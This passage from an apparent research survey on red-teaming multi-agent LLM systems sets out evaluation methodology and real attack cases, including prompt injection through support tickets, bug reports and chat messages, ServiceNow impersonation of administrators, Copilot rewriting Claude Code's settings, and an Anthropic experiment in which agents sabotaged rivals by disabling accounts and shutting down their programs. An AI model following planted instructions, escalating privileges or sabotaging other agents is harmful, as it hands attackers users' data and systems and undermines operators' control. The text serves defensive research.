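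A fixed attack's low success rate may also have nothing to do with the defence. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new attacks for each defence, includes a test in which the fixed attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time with no defence at all, so even a useless filter would have seemed excellent. Adaptive attacks succeeded at a substantial rate against most of the defences that had stopped the fixed attack.

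In a few of AutoDojo's tests, adaptive attacks did worse than the fixed attack, mainly against defences that were already weak. Since an adaptive attacker could always reuse the fixed text, a lower score must come from a poor search or from chance. *APEX* (2026) reports that AutoDojo's attacks on one model were only slightly more successful than the original ones.

*RAISED* (2026) describes an automated attack search that failed completely because the attack generator received no signal about which of its attempts were better, and so could not improve them. The paper rightly does not treat this failure as evidence that its defence is robust. A red team that gets no successes from an adaptive attack should first check that the same method can break the system without the defence, because otherwise the test provides little evidence about the defence.

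Adaptive testing also makes comparison harder, because each system faces different attack texts. If the star and chain versions of the office both leak in 20% of runs, the attacker may have found an easy weakness in one and a difficult one in the other. Researchers can keep the attacker's method and number of attempts the same across systems, but not the attack texts.

*Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) is a benchmark of 21 scenarios that generates attacks on agents live. Researchers then save the attacks and replay them unchanged, on the original target to see whether a success repeats and on other targets to see whether it transfers. A team with ORBIT's layers could do the same for the office assistant by giving the attacker fifty attempts at each architecture, saving every text that worked, and running all the saved texts on both. The live attempts would show how easily an attacker can break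 each system, and the replays would show whether the two systems share weaknesses.

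## Evidence from deployed products and live exercises

In a laboratory, researchers choose what the attacker controls, such as a web page, a message channel or two agents, but it is harder to find out whether real attackers start from those positions. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incident reporting for AI agents, notes that the academic literature is extensive but documented incidents in operation are relatively few. Published experiments also provide little evidence about groups of agents, since only six of the 22 studies that Baek and colleagues examined tested more than one agent. The best evidence from practice comes from security researchers who attacked real products and from people who spent days trying to break live agents.

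### A chatbot user on Amazon Bedrock

Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service for building agents, lets a supervisor agent share work among several specialists. Unit 42's *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents* describes how researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks attacked this feature. They ran a sample application that Amazon publishes for training, in which a supervisor directs three agents that forecast energy use, advise on solar panels and manage peak demand. The attacker is a legitimate user whose only access is through the application's chatbot.

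The attack has four stages. First, the attacker sends a test message to find out which of Bedrock's two modes the application uses, since each produces a different reply. In one mode the supervisor handles every request, while in the other a router sends simple requests straight to a specialist and only complex ones to the supervisor. Second, the attacker asks what the system's agents can do. The supervisor is instructed not to name its agents or tools, but the attacker can infer each agent's role from a general description of their abilities. Third, the attacker words a request so that it reaches a chosen specialist unaltered, and fourth, the specialist acts on it. Unit 42 got the peak-demand agent to describe its tools, and the solar agent to paraphrase its instructions and open a fraudulent support ticket requesting a refund and free credits.

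These attacks worked against an application that used Amazon's default instructions for the supervisor and router. The first stage relies on markers in that text, so the attacker knows more than an ordinary customer would. Unit 42 also had not enabled the step that screens requests before they reach the agents, or Guardrails, which filters inputs and outputs. Amazon suggested turning on the Guardrails setting for prompt attacks, and Unit 42 confirmed that it stopped every attack in the study. Unit 42 found no vulnerability in Bedrock itself.

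Palo Alto Networks sells a product that protects AI systems, and the write-up advertises it. The company therefore has a reason to make the threat look serious, so its finding that Amazon's own filter was sufficient is more credible. But Unit 42 does not report rewriting the attacks to get past the filter, so the test shows only that the filter stops the attacks as written. The write-up gives no success rates and no estimate of how many Bedrock customers leave the filter off.

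Finding a hidden specialist agent and getting a message to it are steps that exist only in a group of agents. A single agent with the same ticket tool might have opened the fraudulent ticket just as readily, but Unit 42 did not test this.

### Borrowed authority in ServiceNow

Interaction between agents mattered more in a flaw that AppOmni found in ServiceNow's Now Assist. An administrator's agent acted on text in a low-privileged user's support ticket. This agent could only read and summarise, but agents that a company publishes to the same channel join one team by default and can discover each other, so it recruited a second agent that could edit records. The second agent copied a confidential ticket into the attacker's ticket, where the attacker could read it. Both agents had the administrator's permissions because the administrator had started the task. ServiceNow's protection against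 prompt injection was on throughout.

ServiceNow replied that the agents were behaving as intended, and it clarified its documentation. Customers can prevent the attack by requiring approval for powerful tools, or limit the damage by putting agents in separate teams. The attacker needed the second agent only because the first could not edit records, so a single agent with both abilities would have given the attacker the same opportunity.

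In October 2025, AppOmni reported another ServiceNow flaw, which an attacker could exploit without an account. ServiceNow had added a channel through which outside agents could exchange messages with its own agents. The same secret key protected this channel in every customer's installation, and the channel identified users by email address alone. Anyone who had the key and knew an administrator's email address could act as that administrator.

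AppOmni considered this impersonation fairly minor on its own, partly because the replies went to an address outside the attacker's control. It became severe because ServiceNow supplied every customer with an example agent that could create records in any table. The attacker could tell this agent to create an account with full administrator rights, then log in. The agent was following what looked like an administrator's request, so the attacker didn't have to trick it. The attacker started with almost no adversary privilege and gained the highest user privilege in the system. The attack needed only one powerful agent, although ServiceNow had built the channel for communication between agents.

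ServiceNow fixed the flaw within a week and removed the example agent. The Hacker News (2026) reported no evidence of exploitation, and the entry in GCVE, a public vulnerability database, lists none. AppOmni calls the flaw the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found yet. Like Palo Alto Networks, AppOmni has a commercial interest. AppOmni (2025) launched a monitoring product for ServiceNow's agents that November, and its account of the ticket attack recommends the product.

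### Coding agents on the same project

Software developers often use coding agents from two companies on one project. Embrace The Red's *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*, a September 2025 post by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, describes how one agent can compromise the other. Instructions hidden in content that GitHub Copilot reads cause Copilot to edit the settings of Anthropic's Claude Code. When the developer next uses Claude Code, it loads the new settings and runs the attacker's program. Some companies had already begun to stop agents from changing their own settings without permission, but Copilot could still change another product's settings.

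This attack requires a second agent, although the two agents never exchange a message and neither company designed them to work together. A red team that tested only one of the products would miss it. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, judged the demonstration not severe enough for an immediate fix. *Privilege Escalation via Confused Deputies in Coding Agents* (Kaplan, March 2026) describes separate experiments with the same technique and explains why it still worked. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a rare direct comparison, in which a coding agent refused a harmful request that it encountered directly but carried it out when another agent delegated it.

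An attack on a product with several agents may also have little to do with how the agents interact. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes IBM Research's 2025 test of a proprietary bug-fixing assistant. One or more agents look for the cause of a bug, and a judge chooses among their answers or takes a majority vote. More agents then write the fix. The attacker can read the project's code and report a bug but cannot change anything, and has to wait for the project's owner to call the assistant.

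The testers put instructions in the bug report and made them invisible on the normal web page. The instructions caused an agent to run commands on the assistant's server, where the testers found copies of other projects' code. The judge could not have prevented this, because it compared the agents' answers only after they had finished their analysis. A single agent with the same command tool would have been just as vulnerable. Owners cannot consent to instructions that the page does not display, though the developers had assumed that an owner who called the assistant was consenting to everything it did.

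The testers had access to the assistant's source code, which made their work faster. Eykholt and colleagues believe a determined outsider could have inferred much of the same information, but they did not test this.

### Twenty researchers and six agents

For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six agents using the open-source agent software OpenClaw. The agents had email accounts and long-term memory, could run commands, and shared chat servers with people and one another. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to break them. Most of the attackers in the published cases did not own the agent and could only send it messages, yet the team identified at least ten significant security breaches.

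In one case, a researcher changed their display name to that of an agent's owner. The agent detected the different account number and refused to cooperate. When the researcher opened a new private channel, where the agent could not see the earlier conversation, it accepted the false name. It then deleted its memory and settings files and gave the researcher administrative access. Several people had tried impersonation without success before one of them found this method, which required only one agent.

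Another researcher persuaded an agent to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and save a link to it. The researcher could still edit the document, and later added text that led the agent to remove people from the server and to send another agent a message designed to make it shut down. The agent also shared the link with another agent without being asked. Shapira and colleagues say this extended the attacker's control to a second agent, but they do not report that the second agent followed the document. The case is good evidence that an attacker can control one agent through a document, but weaker evidence that this control spreads to other agents.

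The clearest harm that required two agents was small. A researcher told two of them to reply to each other's messages, and they continued for at least nine days, using about 60,000 tokens. In other cases, contact between agents helped the defence. One agent complied with a researcher's requests to move files and list directories, while another refused. When the second agent read the first agent's summary of its work, it warned that the requests looked like manipulation, and the first agreed to stop. Their agreement was less useful when both rejected an emailed claim that an impostor had taken over their owner's chat account, because they checked the claim by asking that same account.

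Shapira and colleagues state that they did not aim to estimate failure rates, and they did not record every failed attempt. Readers therefore cannot tell whether ten breaches, for example, came from 100 attempts (a 10% rate) or 2,000 (0.5%). The agents were also unusually exposed, with no restrictions on their tools and, in some cases, full control of their machines. A company's agents might have tighter limits, though some hobbyists' agents probably do not.

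### Sabotage without an attacker

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) includes an experiment with no attacker, inspired by behaviour the company had seen in deployment. Three copies of one model were told to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, and none initially knew about the others. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes per model. Agents running on every model tested sabotaged their rivals, for example by disabling their accounts or repeatedly shutting down their programs.

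With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce, although in some of them one agent had first locked out the others. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement. This harm required the agents to interact, because they were fighting over a shared program. Anthropic does not say how often such conflicts occur in deployment.

A second experiment tested how well groups of four agents combined their knowledge. The facts they all shared favoured the wrong choice, while facts known to only one agent favoured the right one. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups on other models 17% to 36%, compared with nearly 100% for a single agent that had all the facts. As with Vaid's teams, a red team attacking such a group would also need to test it without an attack for comparison.

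Anthropic also tested a listener that received reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still made about 85% of its decisions correctly, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%. The lying source resembles a dishonest member of a group, but it followed a script and could not adapt to the listener.

The Cooperative AI Foundation reviews three recent incidents outside the laboratory. In each, the agents or their operators did the harm, and no intruder had taken over any of the agents.

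### No denominator

One successful attack is enough to disprove a claim that no user of a product can make its agents leak a record, but it does not show how many installations have the same weakness. To estimate that for Bedrock, we would need to know how many customers run groups of agents with the filter off. For the ServiceNow ticket attack, we would need to know how many customers have agents that share a team and use powerful tools without approval. The researchers set up both test systems themselves, and neither report gives these numbers. Yang and colleagues likewise distinguish experimental evidence from evidence of how common a problem is in deployment.

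Counting disclosures also can't show how often attacks succeed, because researchers rarely publish failed attacks on well-defended products. Vendors also influence the count by deciding what qualifies as a flaw. The write-ups on Bedrock, ServiceNow and Copilot mention a CVE number, the standard identifier for a publicly catalogued vulnerability, only for ServiceNow's impersonation flaw, which did not require agents to interact. ServiceNow said its agents were intended to be able to recruit one another, and Microsoft did not treat the Copilot attack as urgent. A search for CVE numbers alone would therefore miss the two product attacks that most clearly needed a second agent.

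The absence of known exploitation is also weak evidence that nobody has used an attack, because criminals have no reason to report a method that still works. In both ServiceNow attacks, the agents act under an administrator's name, so a company might mistake the activity for the administrator's own work.

### Attackers in practice and in the laboratory

The table compares the main cases. The third column gives the authority that the attack used, which often belonged to somebody else.

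| Case | Attacker's starting access | Authority used | Harm shown | Were several agents necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock (Unit 42) | Chatbot account | The application's tools | Fraudulent ticket in a demonstration | Not tested |
| ServiceNow ticket (AppOmni) | Low-privileged account | An administrator's | Disclosure of a confidential ticket | Yes, in that configuration |
| ServiceNow impersonation (AppOmni) | Shared key and an email address | An administrator's | New administrator account | No |
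| Copilot and Claude Code (Embrace The Red) | Text that Copilot reads | The developer's | Attacker's program runs | Yes |
| Bug-fixing assistant (Eykholt and colleagues) | Permission to report a bug | The assistant's server | Commands run on the server | No |
| False owner (Shapira and colleagues) | Chat messages | The owner's | Deleted files and loss of control | No |
| Editable constitution (Shapira and colleagues) | Chat messages and a shared document | The agent's rights on the server | Removal of people from the server | No |
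| Conflicting tasks (Anthropic) | No attacker | Each agent's own | Sabotage between agents | Yes |

In every case with an attacker, the attacker started as an outsider or an ordinary user. This supports laboratory studies that use such attackers, like Triedman and colleagues' work on malicious web pages. The closest match is between Naik and colleagues' database attack and the ServiceNow ticket attack. ORBIT's published experiments leave out indirect prompt injection, which several of the product attacks used.

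None of these attackers began with control of an agent or of the messages between agents, the positions that Xu and colleagues and He and colleagues studied. But outside researchers usually test products through their own accounts and cannot lawfully take over a vendor's message router, so their reports would contain few infrastructure attackers even if such attackers were common. The survey of model routers described earlier shows that at least some people with control of infrastructure abuse it.

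As in Wang and colleagues' extraction attack, an outsider can gain a stronger position during an attack. Once Copilot follows planted instructions, it acts as a compromised agent toward Claude Code. Similarly, the agent with the editable constitution tried to shut down another agent on the attacker's behalf. An experiment that starts with a compromised agent can represent this later stage, but its success rate doesn't account for the difficulty of compromising the agent first. If an outsider takes over an agent in 10% of attempts, and the compromised agent then causes the harm in 60% of those cases, the whole attack succeeds in 6% of attempts.

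## Choosing a scenario and reporting it so that results can be compared

When a red team makes a group of agents do harm, it needs to know exactly what it counted and whether the attack needed more than one agent before it can compare the result with anyone else's. Yang and colleagues audited 44 evaluations of multi-agent security and found that many leave one or both of these questions open.

### What 44 evaluations compared

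Thirteen of the 44 studies calculate their own attack success rate, but they use different units and different conditions for success. In 21 studies, the attack would also make sense against a single agent, but only six of them tested this. In 36, the effect depends on a relation among agents, such as who can message whom or how they vote. Only 12 of these include a comparison that focuses on the relation, for instance by removing a channel. The groups of 21 and 36 share at least 13 studies, since they add up to 57 and there are only 44 studies in total.

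In 42 of the 44 studies, the set of agents is fixed before the run, and the other two let agents create a few new agents. The audit therefore contains almost no evidence about systems in which outside agents join, leave or lose their access during a run.

Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish red-teaming that proves a failure can happen from red-teaming that measures how often it happens. The first kind needs a comparison only when someone attributes the failure to the interaction between agents or claims that one design fails less often than another.

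### Four roles that interaction can play

Yang and colleagues describe four ways interaction can contribute to a security failure. A failure is inherited if it stays about the same when the other agents are removed. The attack on IBM's bug-fixing assistant is probably an example.

A failure is amplified if an agent can produce it alone but interaction with other agents makes it more likely, more lasting or more harmful. In *OMNI-LEAK*, for example, adding an orchestrator made GPT-4.1 leak more often under one kind of attack.

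Some failures appear only when agents or steps combine. *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tests for this with four conditions: no attack, the first attack fragment alone, the second fragment alone, and both together. If harm occurred in 1% of runs under each of the first three conditions and in 30% under the fourth, nearly all the harm in the fourth would be due to combining the fragments.

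Finally, some failures, such as a rigged vote or secret collusion, require more than one agent, so running the attack on a single agent would be meaningless. The researcher has to keep the group and change something within it instead, such as whether the colluding agents can message each other.

Even when a single agent can do the job, equal success rates for the team and the single agent suggest an inherited failure but don't prove it, since a team can add one weakness and remove another. Results for each task would reveal this if the two failed on different tasks.

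### Two studies that both report 60%

Suppose two research teams test refund systems with three agents each. Both run 20 conversations in which a customer makes a false claim. The first team counts each time an agent accepts the claim. The orchestrator accepts it in 17 conversations, the agent that checks deliveries in 17, and the agent that pays refunds in 2. That makes 36 acceptances out of a possible 60, or 60%, although the system paid out in only 2 conversations. The second team counts conversations that ended in a payment and finds 12 of 20, also 60%. By this measure, the first system's rate is 10%.

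Yang and colleagues recommend putting the unit in the metric's name, as in "per-message" or "per-run" success rate, and stating which event is counted. The number of attempts must also be reported. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison of two jailbreaking methods with success rates of 89% and 31%. The first method picked the most promising of 392 responses to each request, while the second produced only one, so the gap doesn't show which method works better.

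### What a comparable scenario needs

A scenario specifies a system, an attacker and a harm. The system should resemble what many developers build, so that the result is relevant to more products. An orchestrator with a few specialists is a reasonable choice, since Wei found that a parent agent leads the others in most public projects with subagents. The report should state who may join the system. It is simplest to start with fixed membership and separately test a version in which the orchestrator can create agents.

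One serious harm is enough. Pooling several would raise the same problem of weights as averaging over architectures.

#### An outcome that a program can check

When a judge has to decide whether an attack succeeded, its errors can make equally safe systems look different. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge classifies 80% of the responses from each correctly. If the judge recognises 76% of the successes on the first system and wrongly flags 16% of the failures, the measured success rate will be 0.5 × 76% + 0.5 × 16% = 46%. If the figures on the second system are 90% and 30%, the measured rate will be 60%.

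Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, instead used programs that inspect the simulated environment, for example to check whether an unauthorised payment went through. They also found that agents in two popular frameworks often carried out a harmful action and then refused the request. A judge that read only the final reply could record a refusal even though the payment had been made.

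Even a program that scores attacks needs an exact definition of success. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour et al., 2025) counts an attack on a customer-service agent as successful only if the agent performs the forbidden action the attacker wanted. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu et al., 2026) also counts a failure if the agent doesn't reach the correct final state. In some of its retail tests, the simulated customer eventually drops the forbidden request and asks for something the policy allows, and an agent that refuses this too has failed. Both definitions are reasonable, but an overcautious agent would look safe in the first study and unsafe in the second. Reporting the forbidden action and the legitimate request separately would avoid this problem.

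#### Ordinary safeguards and the weakest sufficient attacker

Testers should leave on the safeguards that a competent company would use, such as logins, spending limits and the platform's own filters. One such filter stopped Unit 42's attacks on Amazon's sample application.

The attacker should have the least privilege, including knowledge, that makes the harm possible. Nakash and colleagues gave their attacker the airline's full policy. With GPT-4o as both attacker and agent, the attacker succeeded in 70% of attempts, but in only 55% without the component that picks out the relevant rules. Hashemi Rad and colleagues hid the policy from the attacker. A customer who can read the rules on the company's website has an advantage over one who has to infer them from refusals, so a study should give the attacker whichever level of knowledge matches the real system.

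#### Comparisons and stages

If a single agent could do the task, a matched comparison gives that agent the same model, tools, policy and safeguards as the multi-agent system, and gives its attacker the same budget. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) tests a robot task with one, two and three agents. With no attack, the single agent succeeded in 7 of 10 runs, and the two-agent and three-agent teams each succeeded in 2 of 5. The design is sound, but the paper rightly treats these baselines only as reference points, because chance could easily produce this gap in so few runs.

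Counts for each stage show where an attack stopped. *trajectory-judge* (2026) lists eight rules for a refund agent, including verifying the customer, looking up the order, confirming eligibility before moving money and refunding exactly the authorised amount. A tester could check each rule separately. To compare quite different systems, Baek and colleagues suggest three broader levels: a changed response from the model, a changed plan or action by the agent, and a verified unauthorised effect on the system.

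Explaining a failure takes more than a record of everything the agents did. Of the 44 studies in the audit, 20 recorded full traces, but only one reported an explicit graph of which events depended on which. Yang and colleagues add that such a graph doesn't prove causation either, and that researchers should test the suspected path by replaying the run with one step changed or removed.

#### Ordinary work, attempts and error bars

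The same test should include legitimate requests that resemble the attack. *DUMA-Bench* (2026) does this with a pair of refund tasks. In the first, a user urgently demands a refund without an identity check. In the second, a customer requests a refund and completes the check, so an agent that refuses everyone will fail this task.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) shows why such results need error bars. It tested a defence against indirect prompt injection on 112 ordinary tasks. With the defence's multi-agent version, Claude Fable 5's success rate fell from 88.4% ± 5.9 to 67.9% ± 8.6, and GPT-5.5's from 87.5% ± 6.1 to 79.5% ± 7.5. Claude Fable 5's loss is too large to attribute to chance. From these intervals alone, GPT-5.5's could be due to chance, although a task-by-task comparison might show a real loss.

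The number of attempts an attacker gets can matter as much as the system. In *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026), an injected prompt failed in all five trials against a group of agents led by a coordinator, but succeeded in three of five when the researchers repeated it up to 15 times per trial. A prompt with a 6% chance of success per attempt would naturally produce both results if the attempts were independent.

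More attempts can also erase the apparent benefit of a defence. Nakash and colleagues found that their strongest defence, reminding an agent of the relevant rules before every reply, lowered the attacker's success rate on the first attempt. With four attempts, the attacker still succeeded against this defence on more than 80% of tasks, averaged over five models.

The budget should also include what happened earlier in the conversation. When Hashemi Rad and colleagues had the customer complete an unrelated, honest request first, the agents' failure rate rose by about 17%, averaged over six models. A test that starts every attack in a fresh conversation would miss this increase.

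Another team can repeat the test only if it can recreate the starting point. Baek and colleagues ask for the model versions and settings, instructions, tools, permissions, topology, initial memory and environment state, and records of the runs.

### A refund system from threat model to results

An imaginary online shop refunds a missing parcel only if the courier's notes confirm that it is lost. The orchestrator talks to the customer, the delivery agent reads the courier's notes, and the refund agent can issue refunds. The notes are free text, which the payment software can't check, so an agent has to read them.

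The serious harm is a refund for a parcel that arrived. The weakest attacker who can cause it is a customer with an account. Someone without an account cannot start a conversation and would gain nothing from a refund, because refunds go only to the card used for the purchase.

| Field | Refund scenario |
|---|---|
| Architecture | Star with an orchestrator and two specialists, fixed membership |
| Attacker | A customer who received a parcel and wants the money back as well |
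| Knowledge | The published refund policy, but nothing about the agents |
| Can alter | Own chat messages |
| Persistence | One conversation, with nothing carried over to the next by the system |
| Budget | Three conversations per order, each with up to ten messages, all replies seen |
| Protected property | No refund for a parcel that the courier delivered |
| Success condition | The payment ledger contains a refund for the order |
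| Safeguards | Login, refunds only on the customer's own orders and up to the price paid, the platform's standard filter |

If a program can recognise the harm after a test, the company could often use the same program to block it beforehand. The refund scenario avoids this problem because its check uses a list of orders that should not be refunded, which the shop doesn't have for its real customers. The testers create 200 orders whose parcels have arrived and write courier notes that say so in varied wording. Any refund on these orders is wrong, so the program only has to look up the 200 order numbers in the ledger.

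A language model plays the dishonest customer and revises its story after each refusal. The testers then repeat the attack on a single agent that has all the team's tools and runs on the same model as the team. The customer develops its story from scratch against this agent, because messages refined against the team might be tailored to the team's weaknesses.

Two further tests involve no attacker. In one, honest customers ask about the same 200 delivered parcels, perhaps because a neighbour took them in, and accept the answer. This measures how often the system pays refunds by mistake. In the other, customers claim for 200 parcels that really were lost, and the system should refund the exact price. The results below are invented, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

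| Measure, out of 200 orders | One agent | Three agents |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery agent reports a delivered parcel as lost, first conversation | – | 8 |
| Orchestrator tells the refund agent to pay, first conversation | – | 40 |
| Refund paid, first conversation | 10, or 5% (3–9%) | 24, or 12% (8–17%) |
| Refund paid within three conversations | 22, or 11% (7–16%) | 54, or 27% (21–34%) |
| Refund paid by mistake to an honest customer | 1, or 0.5% (0–3%) | 3, or 1.5% (1–4%) |
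| Genuine claims settled correctly | 184, or 92% (87–95%) | 180, or 90% (85–93%) |

The attack works on one agent but more often on three, which points to amplification. The intervals for the first conversation overlap slightly, but both systems faced the same orders, so their results can be compared order by order. Suppose that both paid on 6 orders, only the team paid on 18, and only the single agent paid on 4. If neither system were more likely to pay, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 230 tests. Mistakes without an attack explain little of the team's 12%, since it paid only 1.5% of honest customers.

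The counts for each stage help locate the fault. The delivery agent misread the notes in only 8 conversations, yet the orchestrator ordered a refund in 40, including at least 32 where the report was correct. The refund agent refused 16 of those 40 refund orders. Improving the delivery agent would therefore help very little, but sending its report directly to the refund agent might help a lot.

To test that idea, the red team should replay all 200 conversations with this one change and compare them with an unchanged replay. Replaying only the 24 successful attacks would make the change look more effective than it is, since some of those attacks would fail on replay even without it. The dishonest customer should also be allowed to adapt to the new design.

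Anyone who quotes this result needs to give more than the 27% figure. A fair summary would be that a logged-in customer with three conversations per order obtained refunds on 27% of 200 delivered parcels from the three-agent system, and on 11% from a single agent with the same tools.

### The case against relying on one scenario

Developers may tune their systems to a standard scenario, just as they can to ORBIT's library of attacks, so a pass could be misleading. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) tested attacks on AgentDojo, an established benchmark for agents with tools. Attacks with a fixed target succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 0.8% of the time on the first attempt. Attacks that aimed for an incorrect result close to the user's own task succeeded 13.7% of the time, and 32.4% within three attempts. A developer who had tuned a system against the fixed targets could easily have missed this weakness.

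Keeping the test orders secret and replacing them regularly would make tuning harder. An adaptive attacker also helps, because there is no fixed text to memorise. But neither measure would stop a developer from protecting refunds and neglecting everything else. To prevent that, testers need several scenarios with different harms, such as sending a customer's address to a stranger or cancelling someone else's order. If all the scenarios use the same threat-model fields and results table, readers can compare the designs on each harm separately.

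Broad coverage takes a lot of labor and money. Chen and colleagues report that their platform and its 6,682 tasks took 17 specialists more than 16,000 hours over 20 months, plus $120,000 in model usage fees. A shared format, or a framework such as ORBIT, would let different teams contribute one scenario each.

#### Threats that work only together

A test with one attack channel can miss an attack that needs two or three. Chen and colleagues describe an attack in which an email asks the agent to update an emergency contact, a chat message asks it to transfer a deposit to that contact, and a calendar note tells it to work through its to-do list. Each request looks harmless, but together they lead the agent to send money to the attacker.

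The refund scenario has a similar gap. Customers can often leave an instruction for the driver, which might end up in the courier's notes, where the delivery agent would read it. Testing the chat and the driver's instruction separately would show what each does alone but would miss any effect that needs both. The red team would have to run all four conditions (neither, each alone, and both together).

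Suppose the shop pays on 1.5% of delivered orders with no attack, 12% with the chat attack, 2% with the instruction and 30% with both. The chat attack alone adds 10.5 points and the instruction alone adds 0.5, so the combined rate would be 12.5% if the effects added up. The other 17.5 points come from using the two together.

This works for one suspicious pair of factors but soon becomes impractical, because ten factors with two settings each have 45 pairs and 1,024 combinations. Someone has to guess which combinations an attacker would try, so a standard scenario can't replace open-ended red-teaming, but it can give a red team a way to measure the combinations it thinks of.

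#### Results that stay in one system

A refund result may generalize poorly even to other customer-service systems. With GPT-4o as both attacker and agent, the attack by Nakash and colleagues succeeded on the first attempt 70% of the time against an airline agent and 2.5% of the time against a retail agent. The airline agent had to apply complicated rules on fares and cancellations, while the retail agent mainly had to verify the customer's identity first. Zhang (2025), in *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, likewise found large differences among ten service industries, with airline support the easiest to exploit. These studies used older models, but even with newer ones, a rate from one industry could stand in for another only if the differences between tasks had disappeared.

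A shared reporting format lets another team change one thing, such as the model, and see what difference it makes. But a company that wants to know its own risk still has to test its own deployment.

### From a simulated shop to a real one

Testing a deployment takes more than one experiment. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues at Australia's Gradient Institute, 2025) organises the problem around validity, meaning whether a test measures what it should and supports the decision to be based on it. The paper deals mainly with unreliable agents inside one organisation rather than with attackers, but its five kinds of validity also apply to the refund scenario.

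| Kind of validity | Question for the refund scenario |
|---|---|
| Content | Do the 200 orders cover the stories that dishonest customers tell? |
| Criterion | Do systems that do better in the test lose less money to false claims later? |
| Construct | Is a refund in the ledger a good sign that someone manipulated the agents? |
| External | Would the agents behave the same way in the live shop? |
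| Consequential | What happens if the shop launches because of a result that turns out to be wrong? |

The honest customers in the scenario help with construct validity, because they show how many refunds are simply mistakes. No simulation can settle the question of external validity by itself, so Reid and colleagues recommend four stages of testing, each exposing the organisation to somewhat more harm than the last: simplified simulations, an isolated but realistic copy of the system, a limited pilot, and full deployment with monitoring. If the results of two stages differ, the organisation should find out why before moving on.

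For the shop, the second stage would use a copy of its own order software and the instructions it plans to deploy. The pilot might limit refunds to $20 and require an employee to approve each one. Reid and colleagues warn that such close supervision can hide faults that appear once people supervise less closely, so the shop should record what the agents would have paid without approval. It should also repeat earlier tests after changing an agent's instructions or adding a tool, since either change effectively creates a different agent.

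Reid and colleagues also suggest multiplying a failure rate from simulation by a safety factor, with a larger factor where the simulation is less trustworthy. A rate of 12% and a factor of 2 would give a planning figure of 24%. The choice of factor is largely a judgement, and the method doesn't work when a test finds no failures, because any multiple of zero is zero. In that case, the shop could multiply the upper confidence limit instead. With no refunds in 200 orders, the limit is about 1.5%, and a factor of 5 would give 7.5%.

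Pilot results could replace some of this guesswork, but only if someone attacks the pilot, since real fraudsters may not turn up during a short trial. After launch, the shop again won't know which claims are false. Employees could solve this by placing real orders, receiving the parcels and claiming that they never came. The success condition would be the same as in the simulation, so the shop could compare the two rates directly.
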